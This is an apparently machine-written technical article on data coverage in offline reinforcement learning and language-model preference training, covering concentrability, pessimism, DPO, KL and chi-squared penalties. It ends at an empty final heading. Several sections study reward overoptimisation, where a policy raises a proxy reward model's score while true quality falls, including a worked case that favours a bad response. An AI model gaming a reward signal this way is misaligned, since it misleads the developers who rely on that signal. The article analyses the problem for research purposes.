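# What data coverage means when a language model generates novel responses

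## What does it mean for data to cover an action?

Data coverage is the extent to which a dataset supports reliable judgements about the choices that a given decision rule would make. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. It matters most when the system must learn entirely from a record of earlier choices. Developers of language models are in much the same position. They train a model on people's judgements of some responses, then release it to write others that nobody has judged. Whether the old judgements hold for the new responses is a question of coverage. The standard definition is awkward to apply here because researchers wrote it for problems in which the same actions recur.

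### States, actions and logs

A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. A *state* is the situation in which a choice is made, such as a patient's test results or a position in chess. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state. Each action brings a numerical reward and usually leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the total reward it collects on average. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

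In *offline* reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed log of states, actions and the rewards that followed, and cannot try an action to see what happens, as it could in online learning. The *data distribution*, written μ, is the distribution from which the logged state-action pairs came. Hospital records are the usual example of such a log. If no doctor in the records ever chose a certain treatment, no amount of computation on the records alone will reveal how well it works. The new policy is normally meant to do better than the people who produced the log, so it has to choose differently from them, and the log contains less evidence about those choices. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) write in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that reliable optimisation is possible only for policies that the dataset sufficiently supports.

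The *concentrability coefficient* measures how well the log covers a policy. For each state-action pair, the relevant ratio is the share of the policy's steps spent on that pair divided by the pair's probability under μ, the distribution of the logged data. If a pair makes up 10% of the policy's steps and 1% of the log, its ratio is 10. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all pairs. It is 1 when the log matches the policy's own behaviour and infinite when the policy does something that μ never produces.

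Early theory asked for a finite coefficient over all policies at once. In 2008 Munos and Szepesvári analysed fitted value iteration, a method that samples states from μ, estimates how much reward is obtainable from each, fits a function to the estimates, and repeats. The fit controls the average error over μ. The policy that comes out may spend its time in places where μ rarely goes, and an average over μ is little comfort there. So they took the worst case: c(m) is the largest ratio, over every possible sequence of policies, between the probability of being in a state after m steps and that state's probability under μ. Their coefficient C is a discounted average of these,

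C = (1 − γ)² × Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

and in the simplest version of their theorem the expected loss against the best policy is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² × C × (the error of the function fit), plus a term that shrinks with more samples. At γ = 0.9 the first factor is already 180, and C multiplies it.

Munos and Szepesvári assumed a simulator that anyone can query for any action, so the data only had to cover the states. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* derives a bound with the same coefficient for a learner with a single recorded trajectory. The form of the coefficient now in general use covers states and actions together. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the largest ratio over every policy in a class and every time step. Given a suitable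 class of functions to fit, the number of samples needed grows with the coefficient and does not depend explicitly on the number of states. An enormous state space is therefore not a problem as long as the data are spread over the parts that policies can reach.

All-policy coverage is still a demanding condition, because the log must contain plenty of every action that any policy might favour, including terrible ones. No hospital has records like that. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a much weaker condition, *single-policy coverage*, which requires the ratio to be bounded only for one comparison policy, usually the best one. The paper calls this coefficient C*. It equals 1 when the log records only the best policy's behaviour, and rises as the log includes more of other behaviour. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement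 Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that if even C* is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The analysis of language models will depend mostly on such assumptions.

### One state, three actions

A case with a single state shows why anyone would have needed the stronger condition. Suppose there are three actions, each of which either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). Action A succeeds 60% of the time, B 50% and C 25%, but the learner does not know these rates. It has a log of 1,000 trials: 900 of A, 99 of B and one of C. The trial of C happened to succeed.

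| Action | Times logged | Successes | Observed average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 540 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 99 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.55 | −0.55 |

A learner that picks the highest observed average picks C, the worst of the three. A single trial of C succeeds only one time in four, but a misleading success like this becomes close to certain as the number of rarely tried actions grows. With ten actions like C in the log, each tried once, at least one would have a perfect record about 94% of the time, and the learner would pick such an action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a general version. For any log of 500 entries or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss comes from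 the poorly covered actions, even though the best action is covered very well.

Their remedy is to score each action by a lower confidence bound, a figure that its true average is unlikely to fall below. From the observed average they subtract the penalty

b(a) = √( log(2k/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where k is the number of actions, N(a) is how often the log contains action a, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The last two columns of the table use k = 3 and δ = 0.05. The penalty barely touches A and sinks C, and the learner picks A. An action with no logged trials at all gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, hence a score of −1, however good it may really be.

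This way of scoring is called *pessimism*. It needs only single-policy coverage because the limit on its loss against any action a depends only on a's own penalty, b(a). With probability at least 95%, every observed average lies within its penalty of the action's true value. When that holds, the chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as a's, since the method chooses the action with the highest lower bound, and a's lower bound is at most 2b(a) below a's true value. The chosen action is therefore at most 2b(a) worse than a. In the example, it is at most 0.10 worse than A and at most 0.31 worse than B. The limit for C is about 3.1, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

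A policy that always takes action a has a coefficient of 1/μ(a). With the logged shares as μ, this is about 1.1 for A, 10 for B and 1,000 for C. The expected number of logged trials of a, N(a), is the size of the log, N, divided by that coefficient, so the loss against any comparison policy grows like √(coefficient/N). Pessimism is therefore guaranteed to compete with the best *covered* policy, and this guarantee weakens as coverage falls.

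Pessimism guarantees nothing about actions the data doesn't cover. If C had a 95% success rate, the table would look the same and the learner would still choose A. Pessimism protects the learner from actions that only appear good, but it also passes over good actions that the data cannot confirm. It is also not always the best way to use a log. When the best action makes up more than half of the entries, copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the log's size, N, while the lower bound's error falls as √(1/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of the penalty gets the best rate both in this case and when coverage is thinner.

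### Learning from comparisons

Language models seldom come with logs of numerical rewards. Preference training starts instead from comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt x and two responses to it, and marks the better one. To get from these choices to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which every response has a hidden reward r and

probability that y beats y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

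If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine a reward's absolute level. The labels are also noisy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from this formula differed from the labels a noiseless judge would have given.

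A *reward model* is a model, normally a language model with a numerical output in place of the next word, that developers fit so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model to score well on it. Left alone, that adjustment would chase the reward model's mistakes, so the usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model from which the training started:

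average reward-model score − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new policy π writes. The policy that maximises this objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential magnifies errors in the score. With λ = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by 1 becomes about 7.4 times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be.

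The KL penalty depends on distance from the reference policy, whereas the pessimist's penalty b(a) depends on how much evidence the log contains about an action. The KL penalty therefore stays the same whether annotators compared ten responses or ten million. It can stand in for a penalty on thin evidence only to the extent that the compared responses came from the reference policy or one close to it.

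*Reward overoptimisation* is the language-model counterpart of picking action C: the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of them. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value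 at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and led to less overoptimisation, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Raising the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

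Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

The lucky-action effect surely explains part of this, but the simplest version of it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, independent of the true reward, selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on noise, but the gold score would keep rising. Something must therefore make the errors worse as optimisation proceeds. Errors that grow where the data are thin, as they did for action C, are an obvious candidate, though the experiment did not isolate them.

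### A response as one action or as many

To apply any of this to text, one has to decide what the states and actions are. The definitions leave room for two choices.

In the *whole-response* framing, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. The reward comes after that one step, so theorists call the problem a contextual bandit. This framing matches how annotators compare finished responses, and Gao and colleagues use it in their experiments. If the policy and the comparison data draw prompts from the same source, the coefficient is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over prompts and responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy and μ(y|x) is its probability under the distribution that supplied the comparisons.

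For contextual bandits with S distinct states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism loses at most about √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The S/N term accounts for the loss in states where the best action never appears in the log. For a language model, S is the number of distinct prompts, and users constantly send new ones. Once S is as large as N, the bound allows the largest possible loss even if C* is 1. The theorem treats each state as a separate problem, so nothing learnt in one carries over to another.

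Real reward models do apply what they learn from some prompts to others. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that stood in for people. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. None of these prompt-response pairs appeared in the training data, so a count of logged pairs would put coverage at zero. Yet the best gold reward they could reach by selecting responses with a proxy grew steadily with the number of comparisons, though slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slowness, because for the smallest proxy this formula explains 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explains 99.0%. A usable definition of coverage has to account for this generalization across prompts.

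The *token-by-token* framing treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. A language model writes one token at a time, and the state is the prompt and everything written so far (the prefix). The next state is the same text with the new token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the policy's choices. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward normally comes only with the last token, because the reward model scores finished text.

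Under the standard definition, splitting a response into small, common pieces does not make coverage easier. A state contains the entire prefix, so the probability of reaching a response's final token and choosing it equals the probability of the whole response. At that step, the ratio for tokens therefore equals the ratio for whole responses. At earlier steps, the ratio for a prefix is an average of the ratios of its possible completions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. When applied to one policy's text, the step-by-step coefficient of Xie and colleagues therefore equals the whole-response coefficient.

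The framings differ only if one ignores how likely the prefix was and compares just the probability of the next token given that prefix. Suppose that a policy gives every token in a 200-token response 1.1 times the probability that the data distribution would give it. Each token is then very well covered when judged alone, but the whole response is 1.1 to the power of 200, or about 190 million, times likelier under the policy than under the data distribution. Which figure matters for the reward model's reliability depends on how small departures add up. For example, a page in which each sentence is slightly more assured than usual may be unlike anything the annotators compared, even if no single word stands out.

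## Why is almost every generated response missing from the data?

Language models rarely repeat a response from their preference data because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a round figure for a current model, there are 100,000 choices at each position. A prompt therefore has 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible responses of exactly 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) calls this set "finite but combinatorially large".

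Preference datasets are tiny by comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, to their knowledge the largest curated collection at the time. These contain at most 80 million different responses, spread over many prompts. Even if they all answered the same prompt in 200 tokens, they would make up about one in 10^992 of the possible responses of that length.

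Nearly all of those 10^1000 strings are gibberish, so this comparison is a little unfair. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) offers a better basis for a count by measuring a model's *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens it chooses between. A model that picks evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4. If its choices are uneven, the branching factor is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. Formally, it is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Raising the branching factor to the power of the response's length in tokens gives an effective number of responses.

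| Model and task | Branching factor | Effective number of 200-token responses | Length at which the number passes 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, story writing | 4.05 | 3 × 10^121 | 14 tokens |
| The same after training on example responses | 2.35 | 2 × 10^74 | 22 tokens |
| The same after preference training | 2.17 | 2 × 10^67 | 24 tokens |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science and maths questions | 1.28 | 3 × 10^21 | 74 tokens |

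Yang and colleagues measured the branching factors, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The final row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its sampling settings favoured likely tokens more heavily. The lengths are also rough, since the branching factor changes over the course of a response. Even after preference training greatly narrows a model's range of responses, that range remains far larger than a dataset. If all 80 million responses in the dataset were stories written for one prompt, a new story would have more than 80 million effective alternatives by about its second sentence.

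An effective number is a kind of average, so some responses can still repeat. One-word answers and stock refusals recur, as do short phrases inside longer responses, but a complete response of substantial length almost never recurs.

### Missing, impossible and improbable

A response may be missing from the dataset because it is impossible under the data distribution, because it is possible but very unlikely, or just by chance. Its absence therefore doesn't prove that the distribution would never produce it.

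A response's absence from the dataset is weak evidence about its probability. If the data distribution gives a response probability p, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. A prompt with a single comparison has two draws, which both miss a response of probability 30% about half the time. Even with 80 million draws for one prompt, a response of probability one in a billion would be missing 92% of the time. A response of probability 10^−60 would almost certainly be missing too, so absence barely helps to distinguish the two.

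In theory, a language model almost never gives a response zero probability. It turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next and every string has some chance of being the response. If a language model generated the responses being compared, its distribution therefore covers every possible response, including a page of random punctuation, in the formal sense that no ratio of probabilities has a zero in the denominator.

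Developers often sample from a truncated distribution, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and so gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. These zeros don't make coverage any more informative. Suppose that truncation removes 2% of the probability at each step. A 200-token response from the full distribution then avoids every discarded token with probability 0.98^200, or 1.8%. More than 98% of the model's ordinary responses would therefore count as impossible under truncation, many of them because of a few unusual words. It would be strange if a reward model's reliability dropped sharply at that boundary.

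The remaining reason is that any long text is improbable. When the effective number of stories is 2 × 10^67, a typical story has a probability of roughly one in 2 × 10^67 even under the model that wrote it. A tiny probability under the data distribution is therefore not by itself a sign of poor coverage. The concentrability coefficient accounts for this because it is a ratio of the policy's probability to the data's, so if both are small for the same reason, the smallness cancels out. But the differences between the two also multiply over the length of a response.

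### How length inflates the ratio

In the earlier 200-token example, a policy that favoured each token by a factor of 1.1 had a whole-response ratio of about 190 million. At 20 tokens, the ratio would be only 6.7. Doubling the length squares the ratio, so at 400 tokens it would be 3.6 × 10^16. To keep the ratio below 10, the policy could favour each token by at most about 1.2% on average over 200 tokens, or about 0.12% over 2,000 tokens.

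No policy favours every token, so some of the increases and decreases cancel. But the average log-ratio over text the policy writes is the KL divergence, which is positive unless the policy and the data distribution are identical. This divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. So if the policy differs from the data distribution by a steady amount per token, its typical log-ratio grows in proportion to length, and the ratio grows exponentially.

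Measured policies move much further than a factor of 1.1. Song and colleagues trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 44.9 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 for one with 2.8 billion. A log-ratio of 44.9 corresponds to a ratio of about 3 × 10^19, or at least 2.3 per token. Adding an explicit KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, reduced the smaller model's divergence to 27.1, which is still a ratio of about 6 × 10^11. If the reference policy had supplied the comparisons, the concentrability coefficient would be at least as large as these ratios, since the largest ratio can't be smaller than a typical one.

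Song and colleagues also point out that a finite KL divergence guarantees a finite ratio, though the ratio may be exponentially large. The coefficient is therefore finite for these models, but a guarantee that multiplies a reward model's error by 10^19 is useless in practice.

### Why some similarity has to be assumed

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues showed that reward models have some success on new responses, so the models must be using evidence about one response to score another.

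Suppose a method gives every response its own reward and fits these rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison involves only the rewards of the two responses compared, so for a response that nobody compared, a reward of −100 fits the data as well as a reward of 100. More comparisons between other responses don't help determine its reward. A pessimistic learner using this method would give all unseen responses the same minimum score, so it could only repeat responses from the log.

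Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a general proof by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs, each with one of k possible values, and a learner has seen the values of m inputs. There are k^(n−m) ways to fill in the rest, and for any unseen input, each possible value appears in k^(n−m−1) of them. In their example, the inputs and values are the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner knows that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^15 functions that fit the data and send 0 to 0, and another 19^15 that fit the data and send 0 to 9, including a fairly simple cubic. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the preference for "every number goes to itself" comes from them rather than from the data.

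*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the corresponding result for neural networks flexible enough to fit all their training points. For any new input and any value, some setting of the network's parameters achieves the lowest possible training error and outputs that value. A reward model's score for a new response therefore depends on its architecture, earlier training and fitting procedure, as well as on the comparisons it was trained on.

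Learning about unseen responses can still be possible, because the counting argument gives equal weight to every way of filling in the blanks, including the countless ways in which a response's quality has nothing to do with its content. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point about no-free-lunch theorems in general, and argues that real problems share a great deal of structure that neural networks are well suited to learn. That seems right for text, where correcting a comma rarely turns a good answer into a terrible one. Ebtekar and colleagues would reply that past success can't fully justify assuming such structure, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning task to which the same counting argument applies. Some assumption is unavoidable, so a definition of coverage should state which one it uses.

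Song and colleagues ran both cases as small simulations. In one, 100 artificial responses each had 16 numerical features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of those features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. The 50 compared responses varied along all 16 features, so the comparisons showed how much weight each feature had, which was enough to determine the reward of a response that was never compared.

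The other simulation had 500 responses with no features and randomly drawn rewards. The 10,000 comparisons covered half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half anyway, although the data contained no information about their quality. DPO's loss depends on how the policy treats the two responses in a comparison relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely, which shifts probability to other responses. Some of it went to the best response in the first simulation because the features pointed to it, but in the second it went to responses that could have been arbitrarily bad.

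In the successful case, Song and colleagues built the reward from the features, so the features were exactly right. A real reward model has to learn its features, and some of them will be wrong.

### Is every new response an extrapolation?

Perhaps the simplest test based on similarity is to represent each response as a point in space and check whether a new point lies among the old ones. The usual version uses the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation, which people generally consider riskier.

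Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that interpolation in this sense almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. They draw on a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point becomes almost certain to fall outside the dataset's convex hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

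Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to represent each image with 512 numbers, then kept only a random few of those numbers. For ImageNet, which has a million training images, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Language models typically represent text with thousands of numbers, so by this definition practically every new response is an extrapolation.

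The networks still classified images outside the hull very well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. Nearly all inputs fall outside it, so checking whether an input is inside can't separate predictions one should trust from those one shouldn't.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects to the space in which they drew the hull. If data lie along an arc, a new point between two old ones falls outside the straight segment that joins them, even though it is between them along the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to between four and eight, which was enough to preserve its accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority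 of test images fell inside the hull.

Compression can create this impression, as Balestriero and colleagues had shown with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, yet standard methods for drawing such data in two dimensions put many of them in the middle. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is harder to dismiss because the networks could still classify images from the compressed data. His other result is more useful and doesn't depend on settling the dispute. When he kept 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare them with the images outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the networks' mistakes better than whether an image lay inside the hull. The networks were usually right about images just outside the hull if they were close to a training image, and made more mistakes on images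 inside it if they were far from one.

Engineers who optimise against a fitted model, much as developers do with a reward model, have run into the same difficulty. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the practice of confining the search to the convex hull back to 1994, and notes that this may be too conservative in high dimensions. One remedy it describes is to enlarge the hull.

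Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence comes from small image classifiers, and distance may work less well for text. Adding "not" can reverse a response's meaning while barely changing its representation, and translating a response into French changes every word but leaves its quality much the same. Whether two responses count as close depends on the representation, and the best representation for predicting the next word may not be the best for predicting a reward model's errors.

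## Can coverage be a ratio of whole-response probabilities?

The ratio in the concentrability coefficient involves only probabilities, so it doesn't require choosing a representation. Song and colleagues build a theory of preference training on this ratio. They assume that the reference policy generated the compared responses, so the ratio becomes π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which a developer can calculate for any response. This assumption makes the theory much simpler, but real datasets often violate it.

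*Global coverage* is all-policy coverage applied to whole responses, with C_glo as the limit on the ratio. For any response y, one possible policy always writes y, and its ratio at y is 1/π_ref(y|x). So C_glo is at least one divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. With 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, the least likely has a probability of at most 10^−1000, so C_glo is at least 10^1000.

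*Local KL-ball coverage* requires a limit on the ratio only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is below a chosen radius. This limit, C_KL, can't exceed C_glo and may be far smaller. For example, a policy that always writes a string of probability 10^−1000 has a KL divergence of about 2,300, so a radius of 40 excludes it.

### How DPO can favour a response that nobody compared

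Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty: the reference policy's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/λ), then rescaled. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Any policy therefore defines a reward of its own, called its implicit reward. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

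−log σ( λ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − λ log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Developers like DPO because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. But it also never measures the KL divergence on the text that the policy itself would write.

Song and colleagues prove that this omission can be fatal, using a case with one prompt and three responses. Suppose that the reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time, and never C. If A and B are equally good, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy itself. Here are two others that fit the comparisons just as well:

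| Policy | A | B | C | Difference in implicit reward between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Small leak | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 |
| Large leak | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |

The comparisons involve only A and B, and DPO's loss depends only on the difference in the last column. So all three policies have the same loss, even though one of them nearly always writes a response that no annotator has seen.

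The DPO proof also assumes that the implicit reward's level is approximately right, with a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. A small ε rules out a large leak of probability to C but not a small one. With λ = 0.5, moving 2% of the probability to C lowers the implicit rewards of A and B by about 0.01, a squared error of 0.0001. Some leak remains possible for any positive ε. Because the reference policy gives C zero probability, any leak makes the KL divergence infinite and the value of the objective minus infinity.

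This is a worst-case result. It shows that a disastrous policy can fit the data, but not that training will find it. The infinite penalty is an artefact of the example, because a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. But the leak can still happen when the probability is tiny. If the reference policy wrote C with probability 10^−20, the policy that writes it 90% of the time would still have the same DPO loss, and its KL divergence would be about 41.

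Reinforcement learning on a separate reward model differs from DPO if the reward scores are bounded. The resulting policy is proportional to the reference policy multiplied by exp(score/λ), so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training. If all scores lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/λ. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could fail as DPO does, but developers usually clip or normalise its scores.

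Their two guarantees concern the loss against the best policy, measured on the true reward minus the KL penalty:

- DPO: at most a constant × C_glo √ε
- reinforcement learning with scores between −R and R: at most a constant × C_KL √ε, where the KL ball has radius 2R/λ

Here ε is the mean squared error of the reward, implicit or explicit, on the reference policy's responses. The derivation bounds the loss by the reward error on pairs of responses, one from the best policy and one from the trained policy. Training controls the error only on pairs from the reference policy. If each response is at most C times as likely under the best and trained policies as under the reference policy, each pair is at most C² times as likely, so the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of C². Taking the square root gives C√ε.

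Song and colleagues point out that DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent only if the implicit reward is right on every response, and training can make it right only on average. Many researchers had treated the two methods as equivalent because both start from the same objective. Song and colleagues' result separates the methods in theory, but the better guarantee isn't necessarily useful. For example, with scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.05, the KL ball has a radius of 40. If the ball contains a policy that always writes one response whose probability under the reference model is e^−40, C_KL is at least 2 × 10^17.

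### Why a KL penalty is weak pessimism

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by how often the policy writes the response. Both steps shrink the contribution of a rare response. Suppose a policy writes a response with probability 0.01 and the reference policy writes it with probability 4 × 10^−46. The ratio is about e^100, or 3 × 10^43, but the response adds only 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the KL divergence. Song and colleagues note that, in general, a KL divergence of k allows a ratio of up to about exp(k/π(y|x)).

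A huge ratio on one response isn't always harmful. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a response that the policy writes 1% of the time can lower its average reward by at most 0.1. The danger is that the policy moves much of its probability to responses that the reward model misjudges, which a KL penalty may not prevent.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores every ordinary response to a prompt at 5, but gives a score of 10 to one bad response that deserves 0. The reference policy generates the bad response once in 10,000 times, so the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the KL penalty produces the policy in the middle column. The last column uses a chi-squared penalty, which applies to the ratio itself.

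| | Reference policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bad response | 0.01% | 69% | 0.06% |
| Its ratio to the reference policy | 1 | 6,900 | 6 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Average true reward | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The policy in the middle column has a KL divergence of 5.7, which gives a penalty of 2.9. Its score gain of 3.4 exceeds that penalty, so the bad response is worth writing. Doubling λ to 1 would cut the bad response's share to 1.5%, but it would also suppress improvements. A response that really is better by 1 would become only 2.7 times likelier relative to the others, instead of 7.4 times.

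For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't get a meaningful guarantee from single-policy coverage, which limits the ratio only for the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a proof that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for learning offline under a KL-penalised objective. The two claims are compatible because "sufficient" means that some method succeeds, and that method may be more cautious than the ones developers use.

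### Charging for the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared penalty in the last column. Their objective is

average reward-model score − λ × C^π,

where C^π is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses that the policy π writes. It equals 1 when π is the reference policy. Apart from a constant shift and scale, it is the chi-squared divergence between the two. Because C^π is an average, it can be much smaller than the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio.

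C^π measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √( C^π × mean squared error under π_ref ).

For the policy in the middle column, C^π is about 4,730, so the limit is √(4,730 × 0.01), or 6.9. The reward model overrates that policy by an average of 6.9, which is exactly the limit. For the chi-squared policy, C^π is barely above 1, so the limit is 0.1. Penalising C^π therefore counts against policies whose scores are unreliable, as pessimism should. In the theory, λ is proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons, so the penalty weakens as the amount of data grows.

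To avoid training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues build the penalty into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in DPO's loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips the resulting reward differences. The added z penalizes large ratios more heavily, while the logarithm remains because the derivation requires every response to have nonzero probability. If rewards span a range of R, the best policy's ratio can reach roughly exp(R/λ) under a KL penalty, but only roughly 1 + R/λ under the combined penalty. With R = 10 and λ = 0.5, these limits are about 490 million and 21.

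Their main theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the set of policies being searched, Π, contains the best one under the combined penalty. It also assumes that differences in implicit reward never exceed some number V. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, then for any comparison policy π*, a suitable λ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

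J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × V e^(2R) × √( C^π* log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where J is the average true reward and π̂ is the policy that χPO returns. Only the comparison policy's coverage appears, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The factor e^(2R) is a real cost, however: it is 7 for R = 1 and about 400 for R = 3. Choosing the best λ also requires knowing C^π*. Without that knowledge, the guarantee contains C^π* instead of its square root.

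Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO does badly at every λ. The reference policy writes a safe response half the time and each of two others with probability 1/(2n), where n is again the number of comparisons. One of these two is excellent and the other is terrible. There is at least a 6% chance that no comparison includes either, in which case the learner may mistake the terrible one for the excellent one. A small λ then lets the policy shift toward the terrible response. A large λ prevents this, but on another prompt it stops the policy from moving fully to a response that is slightly better. With the best λ for each method, DPO's loss falls like 1/log n and χPO's like 1/√n. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons with χPO, but with DPO it takes the square of the original number.

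### What the summarisation experiments can show

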